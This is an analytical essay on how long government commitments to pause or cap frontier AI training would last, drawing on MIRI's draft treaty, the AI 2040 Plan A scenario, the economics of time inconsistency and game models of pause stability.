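# Durability of Political Commitment to AI Restraint

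## What it means for a promise to restrain AI to last

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, train the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips, and several of the companies say their goal is superintelligence: AI that outperforms the best humans at every cognitive task. Many researchers and campaigners want governments to slow or pause this work. They fear that people could lose control of such systems, or that whoever controls them would hold too much power. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it would be safe.

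A lasting promise to restrain AI would still be in force ten years later, after elections, a recession and a military scare or two. Whether a government would keep its promise that long is an open question even if the usual objections fail, and governments do agree to restraint and inspectors can tell who is cheating.

AI restraint here means a government rule or agreement that slows, caps or pauses the development of the most capable AI systems, at some sacrifice to the country that adopts it. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence built with present methods as a likely cause of human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and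 China. The treaty would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the treaty would prohibit training an equivalent model from scratch. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would take losses. The definition includes sacrifice because later governments have little reason to drop a rule that requires none.

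Durability is how long a commitment stays in force, with governments acting on it, after they adopt it. Reversal is an open decision to repeal a commitment, leave it, suspend it, or strip it of effect while keeping it formally in place. The last of these is the easiest to miss. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty, a technical body can update most definitions, including the FLOP thresholds, unless the United States or China vetoes the change. If both governments lost interest, they could let the thresholds rise a thousandfold, and the treaty would remain formally in force without restraining AI.

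If a pause ends because researchers have solved the problem it was meant to give them time to work on, it has done its job, and ending it is not a reversal. But somebody has to certify that the problem is solved, and a government that wants to end the pause for other reasons can always announce that it is.

### Adoption, detection and durability

Whether governments adopt restraint depends on political will at one moment. MIRI expects that moment to follow an alarming crisis or near miss, a surge of public support, or a change of mind among policymakers. Durability depends on how much of that will remains when the crisis is no longer recent and governments still bear the burdens of restraint.

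Forecasters can therefore answer the two questions differently, and some have. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down. The nonprofit calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Its authors put the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of Luisa Rodriguez's interview with Kokotajlo. Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* gives the range as 3–15% and adds the authors' separate estimate of about 48% that the deal, once made, would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

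Verification can detect secret cheating, but it cannot stop a government that has changed its mind from leaving openly. Plan A estimates that the two governments could locate about 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them into data centres open to each other's auditors. Even if this is right, a president could still publicly withdraw the United States, and the auditors would have nothing to discover. Good verification does help durability indirectly, because the suspicion that a rival is cheating is one of the better reasons to quit.

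### How long the proposals need

MIRI's draft agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues want the halt to continue until AI development can proceed safely, which they say could take decades. The draft provides for a review conference every three years and lets a state withdraw on twelve months' notice. A thirty-year halt would span seven or eight US presidential elections.

Plan A is shorter, and its dates are definite enough to compare with the electoral calendar. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that, in the plan, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election and the winner carries out the policy they campaigned on. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, puts the start of that policy in 2029. The two countries first halt new training runs while they negotiate the rules, then allow capabilities to rise under a shared ceiling. Around 2035, when AI matches top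 human experts at almost all tasks, they impose a near-total pause on further capability gains. They lift the restrictions in 2040, according to the interpretation in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review.

So the deal has to last about eleven years. It must outlast the US presidential elections of 2032 and 2036 and the midterm elections of 2030, 2034 and 2038. Under the two-term limit, a president first elected in 2028 must leave office by January 2037, so at least one successor will inherit the deal. If the first president serves both terms, that successor would take office in the middle of the strict pause, with three years still to run. China has no contested national elections, but Xi Jinping would turn 87 in 2040, so a change of leadership is likely there too.

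Eleven years is also the optimistic case, because Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if researchers have not solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, writes in *Introducing Plan A* that the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal falls apart, so he wants to finish whatever the deal is for within a decade or two. The agreement's expected lifespan is the main reason not to plan for longer, but there are two others. A hidden project running on the missing 1.5% of chips might reach dangerous capabilities after somewhat more than a decade, and better chips and algorithms will eventually put dangerous training within reach of a university laboratory. The expected lifespan also decides the choice between Plan A and its main rival, Plan S (for "shut it all down"), a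 nearly complete halt of unspecified length. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario as saying that readers should prefer Plan S if they think the deal is stable and see little safety benefit in building more capable AI early on. The scenario also says that even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within a decade or so.

Under Plan A, countries keep building data centres, so if the deal collapsed after some years, the race would resume with far more computing power. Kokotajlo's rough guess, in the Lawfare interview, is that ten times the computing power makes AI research three times as fast, and a hundred times makes it ten times as fast. His remedy is for each side to be able to destroy the other's new data centres if the deal breaks. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* doubts that speed is the main danger, and expects that what researchers learn about alignment in the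 meantime would make a resumed race safer. Nobody has the data to settle this disagreement. If Kokotajlo is right, a pause that breaks could in some circumstances be worse than no pause, so one would be worth attempting only if it were likely to last.

### Four pressures

A change of government brings to power people who did not make the promise and may have campaigned against it. Economic pressure builds when restraint looks too expensive, either because of a recession or because people notice the income and services the country is giving up. Lobbying works because companies that lose money under the restraint can keep funding efforts to repeal it long after the public has lost interest. A security crisis makes leaders fear that a rival will gain a military advantage while their own country keeps to the limits.

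None of these four pressures is unusual. In February 2025, weeks after a new US administration took office, governments met in Paris for the latest in a series of AI summits that had begun at Bletchley Park in Britain with a focus on safety. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, recalls that safety advocates had expected the process to keep some respect even if priorities shifted, and admits that they were wrong. Plan A expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies. Kokotajlo's example of how the deal might break is a conflict over Taiwan. The pressures can also arrive together, as all four would in a Taiwan crisis in an election year, with chip supplies cut and markets falling.

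### Who can undo an American commitment

The effect of these pressures depends partly on how many people have to give in to them. An American promise to restrain AI could take six legal forms.

| Form | Who makes it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten understanding | Leaders, by word or conduct | Either side, by acting differently |
| Executive order (a directive to the executive branch) | The president | Any later president, alone, with a new order |
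| Agency rule | An agency using powers from Congress, normally after public notice and comment | The agency, through a new rulemaking with reasons that satisfy a court; Congress, by law; a court that finds the rule unlawful |
| Executive agreement (an international agreement without the two-thirds Senate vote) | The president, sometimes with approval from ordinary majorities in Congress | Usually a later president, on the agreement's exit terms |
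| Statute | Both houses of Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each house over a veto | The same bodies, by passing a new law; a court that finds it unconstitutional |
| Senate-approved treaty | The president, with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present | In practice a president alone, after any notice period in the treaty |

The rows run roughly from the easiest form to make to the hardest, but the forms that are harder to make are not always harder to undo. A new president can revoke an executive order within hours of taking office, as President Trump did in January 2025 with President Biden's order on AI safety. A statute is much harder to undo, because repealing a law, like passing one, usually takes 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. A treaty is the hardest to make, yet it is easier to leave than a statute is to repeal. The Constitution requires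 two-thirds of the Senate to approve joining a treaty but has no rule about leaving one, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own authority. When members of Congress challenged President Carter's termination of the defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court declined in 1979 to decide the case. Congress has since tried to restrict withdrawal from one treaty, with a 2023 law that forbids the president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress.

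A serious AI commitment would probably need two of these forms. An international agreement binds governments, but companies train the AI, so each government also needs domestic law to make them comply. MIRI's draft requires every member to create or empower an agency to do this, and under Plan A each country regulates its own firms while the others check. Having both forms doubles the places where a reversal can happen, but it also gives some protection if one is reversed. If Congress had written the training cap into a statute, the cap would still bind American companies after a president left the treaty, though a president who disliked the statute could enforce it weakly while waiting for Congress to repeal it.

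The commitment looks weakest in its early years. MIRI imagines the two governments starting with a joint pledge not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then moving through voluntary disclosures and negotiated limits to the full agreement. The first steps are near the top of the table, where the reversal cost is lowest. Reversal cost is everything a government loses by going back on its word, including legal effort, votes, diplomatic trust and whatever other countries impose in retaliation. A president can leave a treaty by sending a letter, so the legal effort can be small even when the other losses are large.

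### The annual hazard

Talk of a commitment being "fragile" or "robust" is hard to compare across cases, and a little arithmetic helps. The annual hazard, written h, is the chance that a commitment ends in a given year, given that it has lasted until then. The chance that it survives one year is 1 − h. To survive two years it has to get through the first and then the second, which gives (1 − h) × (1 − h). If the hazard stays the same, the chance of lasting T years is

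(1 − h)^T

At a hazard of 5% a year, the chance of lasting ten years is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

The 5% is an illustration, not an estimate for AI, but it shows how quickly a modest yearly risk accumulates. At that rate, a commitment has a 57% chance of lasting Plan A's eleven years and a 21% chance of lasting thirty. For an 80% chance of lasting thirty years, the yearly risk would have to stay below about 0.75%.

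Real hazards vary over time. If the risk is 2% in ordinary years and 15% in 2033 and 2037, the first years of new presidential terms, the chance of surviving Plan A's eleven years is again about 60%, but those two years account for nearly two-thirds of the danger. A legal form that a new president cannot undo quickly would then help a great deal. The hazard may also change as the commitment ages. Policies create agencies, jobs and investments, and the people who have a stake in these later defend the policies. Political scientists call this policy feedback, and it would lower the hazard. The income that a country gives up by restraining AI may grow every year, which would raise the hazard.

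No government has yet held back frontier AI for years, so nobody can calculate h by counting how many such pauses survived, and the evidence has to come from other sources. Political theory explains why governments break promises they meant to keep, but it doesn't provide a rate. Formal models and expert forecasts give rates that are only as good as the judgements behind them. Researchers have counted how long treaties, laws and executive orders last, but few of those required a country to give up anything as lucrative as AI. Treaty texts set out how a state may lawfully leave, and the histories of arms control and climate agreements record what governments did when leaving became tempting. Economic estimates, opinion surveys and the 2026 US election campaigns are more informative about the pressures on a commitment than about how long it will last. The record of AI policy is the closest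 match in subject, but it covers only about three years and one change of US president.

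## Why governments break promises they meant to keep

A government can make a promise sincerely and still break it a few years later. Economists and political scientists have identified several ways this happens, most of which don't require the government to be stupid or dishonest.

### Time inconsistency

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government which always picks the best policy for the current situation can end up worse off by its own standards. One of their examples is a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody built houses there, but if the houses existed, it would want dams and levees to protect them. The government announces that it will build no flood defences. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere, but they can see that once the houses are standing, protecting them will be the sensible thing to do. So they build houses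 on the flood plain, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

This is time inconsistency: the promise was best when the government made it, and is no longer best when the time comes to keep it. Kydland and Prescott set it out in a model with two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in each period, x₁ and x₂ what people do, and S the welfare of society. A government that chooses π₂ only when the second period arrives has to take x₁ as it finds it, so it adjusts π₂ until

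∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0

At that point a further small change in policy would bring no more benefit, either directly or through what people do next. A government planning from the start would add another term to the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The extra term is the effect of the later policy on earlier behaviour, and it exists because people look ahead. By the second period, people have already built their houses or stayed away, so a government deciding then has no reason to consider that effect. The result requires very little conflict, and Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it holds even in a society of identical households.

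AI companies under a pause would be in much the same position as people considering building on a flood plain because they expect the government to protect it later. If the companies expected the pause to end early, they would keep their research teams together and stockpile chips. After five years there would be a large stock of underused computing power, and the government would have more to gain from lifting the pause than when it imposed it. Plan A, which lets countries keep building data centres, would be vulnerable to this problem.

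The United States might promise to restrain its AI development partly to get China to slow down. Once China has moved its chips into monitored sites and its researchers have found other work, the promise has served that purpose, and an American government thinking only about the future might do better by racing ahead.

Governments have a reason to keep their promises, because one that breaks a promise is likely to struggle to get anyone to accept the next. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, a study of royal borrowing in seventeenth-century England, North and Weingast (1989) argue that this concern for reputation often works, but that a king who may lose his throne in this year's war cares much less about next decade's loans. Rulers have often defaulted under the strain of major wars. A government that thought a rival was about to gain a decisive lead in AI would care less about its reputation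 for the same reason.

### Successors

In Kydland and Prescott's model, the government's preferences stay the same, but elections can bring in a government with different ones. *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt* (Alesina and Tabellini, 1990) models two parties that alternate in office and disagree about how to divide spending between two public goods. Each party borrows more in office than a neutral planner would, because it can spend the money on the good it prefers while some of the repayment comes out of what its opponents would have spent on theirs. Debt is higher when the parties disagree more.

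Debt is useful here because the next government inherits it whether it agrees or not. A government that favours AI restraint cannot order its successor to continue, but it can change what the successor inherits, for instance by scrapping chips or signing a treaty that allies would be angry to see broken. Opponents of restraint can do the same by approving and subsidising data centres while in power. If the model applies to AI policy, both sides will do more of this as their disagreement grows.

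*Voting on the Budget Deficit* presents a related model with a more discouraging result. Before anyone knows who will hold the majority, the efficient arrangement is a balanced budget. But a balanced-budget amendment does not last under majority rule, because whoever holds the majority at the time would rather borrow. Wide initial agreement on AI restraint would likewise be poor protection if a bare majority could later repeal the restraints.

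Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider the successor problem for a different promise about AI, an American pledge not to use advanced systems to threaten the survival of other countries. They call the problem "type shift". By making a large sacrifice, the present government may convince a rival that it is sincere, but the rival learns little about the next government. They also describe "power shift", in which the gain from breaking the promise comes to exceed the penalty. A fine or a diplomatic rupture that looks severe today may look trivial to a country that expects AI to make it vastly richer.

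### Who fights for repeal, and who defends the rule

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Suppose a cap on AI training costs one company $10 billion a year, and 340 million Americans each value the extra safety at $50 a year. The public gains $17 billion a year, so the cap is worth having. But the company could sensibly spend billions a year trying to remove it, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to defend a benefit worth $50.

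Restraint might also bring concentrated benefits to some groups, such as workers whose jobs it protected, and by Olson's reasoning they would organise too. It is hard to predict which side would have more influence.

*Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) follows what happened to major American reforms after Congress passed them. It covers reforms that serve the general public and have no powerful interest groups behind them, which *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) describes as the hardest kind to achieve. Timing adds to the difficulty. Kamarck, who ran the Clinton administration's programme to overhaul the federal government, writes in *Reinventing Reform*, a review of Patashnik's book, that reform is almost always unpopular at first and that the politicians responsible are often out of power by the time the benefits appear.

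Support for a policy can collapse quickly when people have to pay before they benefit. A 1988 law reforming Medicare, the US health insurance programme for the elderly, required elderly people to start paying premiums immediately for benefits they would receive later. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government, their protests led to the law's repeal. The main benefit of AI restraint is harder to notice than the benefits promised to those pensioners, because it consists of something terrible not happening.

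### The prevention problem

If restraint works, it removes the visible harm that justified it, so after some quiet years, people who always thought the danger was exaggerated will say that events have proved them right.

If a pause prevents all disasters, voters will see a quiet year whether or not the danger was real, so a quiet year should not change a careful voter's mind in either direction. On this view, support falls because memories of the original scare fade, or because people mistake the quiet for evidence that there was no danger.

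A partial pause, which allows some development to continue as Plan A does, gives voters better grounds than a full pause for losing faith if all goes well. Suppose a voter starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the danger is real, and that a real danger would have a 10% chance each year of producing some visible incident under the partial pause. After five years without one, that voter should lower their estimate to about 37%. A partial pause also gives researchers more capable systems to study, and what they find could raise the alarm again. A government that wanted restraint to last would therefore have reason to fund that research and publish it.

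### A constructed example

These mechanisms all bear on one comparison. Let C be the forgone gains, the income and advantage a country gives up by restraining AI. Let B be the benefit the government believes it gets from restraint, and R the reversal cost. The government keeps restraint while

C ≤ B + R

The numbers in this example are invented. C starts at 40 and grows by 30% a year, B is 80 and R is 40. Restraint ends when C passes 120, three times its starting value, which takes ln 3 / ln 1.3, or about 4.2 years.

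| Case | How long restraint holds |
|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 4.2 years |
| A new government believes in half the benefit (B = 40) | 2.6 years |
| The same government, with the reversal cost doubled (R = 80) | 4.2 years |
| Starting numbers, but C grows by 10% a year | 11.5 years |
| Starting numbers, but R grows by 20% a year | 6.2 years |
| Starting numbers, but R grows by 30% a year | No end |

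The sceptical government in the second row could also take office later. If it arrives in year three, C has already reached 88, which is above the government's limit of 80, so it withdraws at once. Its predecessor, with a limit of 120, would have stayed for another year or so.

A fixed penalty for breaking a commitment works badly when the temptation to break it keeps growing. With C growing at 30%, R would have to be about 637 instead of 40 for the commitment to last the eleven years that Plan A needs. A penalty that starts small but grows as fast as the forgone gains is enough to hold the commitment indefinitely. Growth in B can do the same, if people come to think that AI's dangers are growing as fast as its profits. Much of the argument for restraint depends on their coming to think so.

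Theory of this kind can identify the mechanisms and the direction of each one's effect, but not the size. A more sceptical successor shortens restraint, and a higher reversal cost lengthens it. Whether C grows by 10% or 30% a year determines whether restraint lasts as long as Plan A or fails soon after the first presidential term ends, and reasoning about incentives cannot settle which growth rate is right. Nobody has measured diplomatic trust in the same units as lost income. Game models of a US–China pause have to assume such values, and counts of how long laws survive measure something cruder. Kydland and Prescott acknowledged this limit in their own field, writing that the structures they analysed were a long way from a tested theory of economic fluctuations.

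### Delegation

One remedy is to give the decision to someone who will not be tempted to break the promise. In Kydland and Prescott's best-known example, a government reduces unemployment for a while by letting prices rise faster than people expect. Once people expect the higher inflation, unemployment returns to its old level but the inflation remains. Many countries have since handed control of interest rates to independent central banks, whose officials do not face election. An AI regulator with fixed terms and its own budget might keep a training cap in place through an election year for the same reason.

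Kydland and Prescott preferred rules to official discretion. They wanted rules simple enough that anyone could see when a government had broken them, and suggested that changes passed by Congress take effect only after two years. They allowed exceptions in emergencies. This would be awkward for AI restraint, because a government is most likely to want to abandon its commitment during a security crisis, and it would itself decide whether the crisis qualified as an emergency.

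Governments can also take back what they have delegated. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, argues that delegation only helps if those who oppose reversing it control a veto point, a body whose consent any change requires. Otherwise, delegation may do harm. An absolute monarch who put a national bank in charge of his debts could easily default by rewriting the bank's charter. An AI agency that a president created by executive order would have the same weakness.

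### Constitutional limits

North and Weingast describe the most famous attempt to provide such veto points. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year, but his lenders did not get the principal back until 1628. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will, and Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on particular loans. From 1694 the Bank of England handled the government's loans, and it would have had to suspend its own payments if the government had stopped paying it. Lenders responded by lending more, and government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697.

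A constitution works only if the people it restrains have reasons to obey it, and North and Weingast give two. Parliament had recently removed a king and could do it again. It also gave the new king, William, enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France, which removed much of his motive for cheating his creditors. In terms of the constructed example, the threat raised R and the taxes lowered C. Proposals for AI restraint tend to concentrate on raising R by making exit difficult. Letting countries have the safer benefits of AI would lower C.

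Historians dispute how much the revolution changed. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) summarises the critics' argument that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688 and that interest rates on government debt did not improve sharply afterwards. The article still defends the idea of a turning point, but with a different list of reforms. Stasavage finds that England's credibility after 1688 rose and fell depending on which party was in control. Lenders were a minority in Parliament, but they were protected by their place in the Whig party, a coalition that voted together on religion and foreign policy as well as finance. He concludes that multiple veto points improve credibility on average, but are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. In 1715 some in France proposed limited government because it would make repudiating the debt easier.

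His argument also implies that veto points protect whatever happens when nobody can agree. If a government's revenue collapses and it must raise taxes to keep paying its debts, a single body with a veto can cause a default by refusing. A training cap has the same problem if better algorithms let developers build more dangerous systems with the same computing power, because the cap must then fall over time to keep restraining developers. Under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China can veto a change to the threshold, so either could let the treaty weaken by blocking every update.

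### Policy feedback

A policy may also create its own defenders. The political scientist Paul Pierson wrote in 2005 that "public policies can reconfigure politics", and *Policy Regime Perspectives* quotes him when it connects this feedback to durability. Medicare's beneficiaries, for example, were strong enough to defeat the 1988 reform they disliked. Patashnik and Zelizer call Medicare a tremendous political success, although it did not lead to coverage for other groups as some of its sponsors had hoped.

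Policies can strengthen their own political support or undermine it. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, use the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, to distinguish the two kinds. They complain that analysts usually ask whether a proposal can pass and rarely ask whether it will build a constituency afterwards.

AI restraint looks weak on this test. It would create inspectors, safety researchers and perhaps some firms that sell monitoring equipment, but these groups are small compared with the industry they would restrain. Patashnik found that lasting reforms break up the existing policy subsystem, the settled arrangement of interests around an issue. A pause would leave much of that arrangement in place, with the same companies and investors waiting for it to end. The pause would be more likely to last if those companies could make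 good money from products below the cap, and so came to fear a renewed race that might ruin them. Researchers have tested whether such feedback protects climate laws, but for AI it remains a hope.

### The case against binding later voters

All these remedies make it harder for a future government to do what it wants, and the future government may be right. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and proposed that every law should lapse after nineteen years. The objection is especially strong for AI because a pause is supposed to produce knowledge. Voters in 2036 should understand the danger much better than the voters who agreed to the pause, so it would be strange to give the earlier voters the final word.

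Defenders of entrenchment can answer that refusing to restrain AI also binds later voters. A later government can lift a pause, but voters could not reverse a loss of control over a superintelligence. This is a strong reply for anyone who thinks the danger is substantial, but people who doubt the danger will see the pause as the source of irreversible losses, because people would die during it from diseases that more capable AI might have cured.

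A rule could state in advance what evidence would end the pause, so that a government acting on new knowledge could leave without breaking its promise. But somebody would have to judge the evidence, which brings back the problems of delegation. Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay before a rule change takes effect needs no such judge. It would prevent a government from ending the pause in a panic, but still allow it to leave if it had really changed its mind. However, if the forgone gains were growing by 30% a year, they would be about 70% larger by the time the change took effect.

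## Models and forecasts of how long an AI pause would hold

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long two rival countries could keep up a pause. The main result is that a pause becomes harder to sustain every month, even if both sides obey it, because computing power keeps growing.

### Catching up with a paused leader

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower improves its AI through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for absorbing what the leader has discovered. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month (10.6% in the main example), so the follower gains less from it as the gap narrows.

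Suppose the leader stops. Let G be the gap, δ the share of it that diffusion closes each month, and a the speed of the follower's own research. If a stays constant, the follower draws level after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. In Gan's full model, research also speeds up as AI improves and computing power grows. Diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at first, but as the follower gets closer there is less left to absorb, so it needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag.

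If both countries stop, the gap stays the same, but Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A follower that secretly restarts one year into the pause therefore has twice the research capacity it had on the first day. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months if it restarts at the beginning of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

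In this model, the catch-up time is also how long the leader has to discover a secret restart and respond before losing its lead. Inspectors who need ten months to discover cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause, but if the follower restarted a year later, it would catch up before they noticed.

### How much monitoring a country will pay for

Gan gives each country the same four payoffs.

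| What happens | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It breaks out, and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival races | 0.6 |

Without monitoring this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5. With monitoring, a country that cheats may be out of luck: if inspectors catch it in time, its rival restarts too, and the cheat ends up with 1.0 instead of 3.2. Let q be the chance that they catch it in time. Cheating does not pay as long as

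q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which requires q to be at least 32%. That is surprisingly low, but it only makes cheating unattractive on average. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, and a government that regarded a successful breakout as a disaster would want much better odds.

If inspectors would discover cheating an average of m times a month, and the window is w months long, the chance that they discover it within the window is q = 1 − e^(−mw). For q to reach 32%, m × w must be at least 0.383, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. Gan subtracts 27m from each country's payoff for monitoring. Each country gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, so neither will accept m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by this limit gives a critical window of 6.89 months.

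The follower's catch-up time drops to 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth, and both governments would refuse to pay for it at the next review. Nobody has cheated by then, and both countries still have the same values and the same gap between them, but the agreement ends in an open reversal.

| Version of the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
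|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| A country needs two months to restart after an alarm | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer, so each country gains more from keeping it and is less tempted to cheat. The pause Gan models is due to end after 36 months, and a follower that restarted after month 31.8 would not catch up before then. The calculation therefore stops applying at month 31.8, though cooperation has not failed by that point.

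The inputs are illustrative. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, and that the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The dates also change greatly with the inputs. The payoffs in the main example assume milder dangers than the AI Futures Project's scenario, from which Gan takes several other inputs. Under that scenario's dangers, cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, a race would be so deadly that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a breakout, so its threat to restart would not be credible. If the danger of full-speed development is 25% instead of the scenario's 75%, the pause is worth so little that it fails almost immediately.

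Gan's model is also not an independent check on Plan A, because the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time it borrows from the scenario are both the AI Futures Project's judgements. The model's durations do not transfer directly to Plan A either, because Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, whereas Plan A's strict pause begins when AI reaches about the level of top human experts, which is where Gan's model stops.

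A more basic doubt is whether catching up with the leader would matter. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top-expert level first, in month 39.6. So the response window matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance if a country could use it in a military crisis. The direction of the change does seem robust. If computing power keeps growing, inspectors have to get faster during the pause to provide the same protection.

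### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a self-interested government would keep a pause under some conditions, though critics of a pause often say none would. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence.

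In their game, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which is ruinous for both. Winning safely is worth 1, and the harm from losing control, L, can be greater than 1. The winner's advantage, W, is how much a state loses by coming second, from nothing (0) to everything (1). The game also includes the capability gap between the states and a measure, σ, of how uncertain they are about what superintelligence requires.

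If its rival is pausing, a state does best to pause too when

L ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × p − 1

where p is the rival's chance of winning if both pause. There is another threshold, higher in the cases that Roussel and colleagues plot, above which a state would pause even if its rival were racing. Comparing both states' thresholds produces four "strategic worlds":

- In Safe Harmony, both states pause, and that is the only stable outcome.
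- In Trust, each state pauses if it expects the other to, and races if it doesn't.
- In Subversion, the state that is ahead pauses, while the one behind races to overtake it.
- In Preemption, both race.

Their formulas give the following results for bitter rivals (W = 1) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1).

| Cost of losing control (L) | Evenly matched rivals | One rival has an 88% chance of winning |
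|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 2.5 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

Between evenly matched rivals, a pause becomes possible once L reaches about 1.6. If the state that comes second loses only 70% of the prize, the threshold falls to 0.8. A deal that shared the benefits of AI could therefore make a pause easier to keep.

Plan A would let China catch up, which the table shows could help or hurt a pause. When L is 2.5, the weaker state would break the pause while it is behind, but closing the gap means the pause could hold. When L is 5, closing the gap makes a pause depend on trust that it didn't need before. Gan's model counts more clearly against Plan A. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. This is below the critical window from the first day, so the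 pause could not begin, though at half the monitoring cost it could at least do that.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They cite the open letters of 2023, President Biden's executive order, the Bletchley summit and the founding of AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and the next president revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. Governments can also become less worried, and a one-shot game cannot show what would then happen to a pause.

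### Putting an election into the models

Gan treats each country as a single actor with fixed values, as do Roussel and colleagues. Roussel and colleagues admit that this leaves out the contest for the American presidency, in which a ruling party may choose short-term policies that conflict with the country's long-term interests. But a modeller can crudely represent a change of government by giving one country new values partway through.

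In Gan's main example, both governments believe that a race carries a 40% chance of catastrophe. Suppose the United States is the leader, and its new president puts the chance at 30%. Gan does not run this case, but the result can be calculated from the paper's formulas. Racing would be worth 1.3 to the American government instead of 1.0, so the government would gain only 1.2 from the pause and would pay for less monitoring. Cooperation could then last until about month 12. If the president took office in month 15, the United States would refuse to continue at the next review. A president who put the chance at 20% would not support the pause at any date.

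A disagreement of ten percentage points therefore shortens the pause by more than a third, and experts differ on this question by far more than ten points. An election could also bring in a president who is more worried than the last one, but that would not necessarily extend the pause, because China must also be willing to make the sacrifices a pause requires.

In the Trust world, a pause can collapse without anyone's values changing. If Beijing expects the next American president to race, its best response is to race too, and it might start before the inauguration. A few bad polls for the incumbent could be enough to trigger this.

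### The odds that Plan A's authors give it

Forecasters can take account of elections, wars and accidents without modelling them, but others may not be able to see how they did it. Friedman reports a forecast of a 48% chance that Plan A's deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years, but doesn't give the reasons for that number or explain how the forecast defines "seriously impaired". It is unclear, for example, whether a deal that suspended inspections for a year and then recovered would count.

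If the figure is right and the risk is the same every year, the annual hazard is

1 − 0.52^(1/10) ≈ 6.3%

and the chance of surviving the eleven years from 2029 to 2040 is about 49%. The deal also has to happen in the first place. With the two published ranges for that, 3–15% and 5–20%, the chance that governments make the deal and keep it until 2040 is between about 1.5% and 10%.

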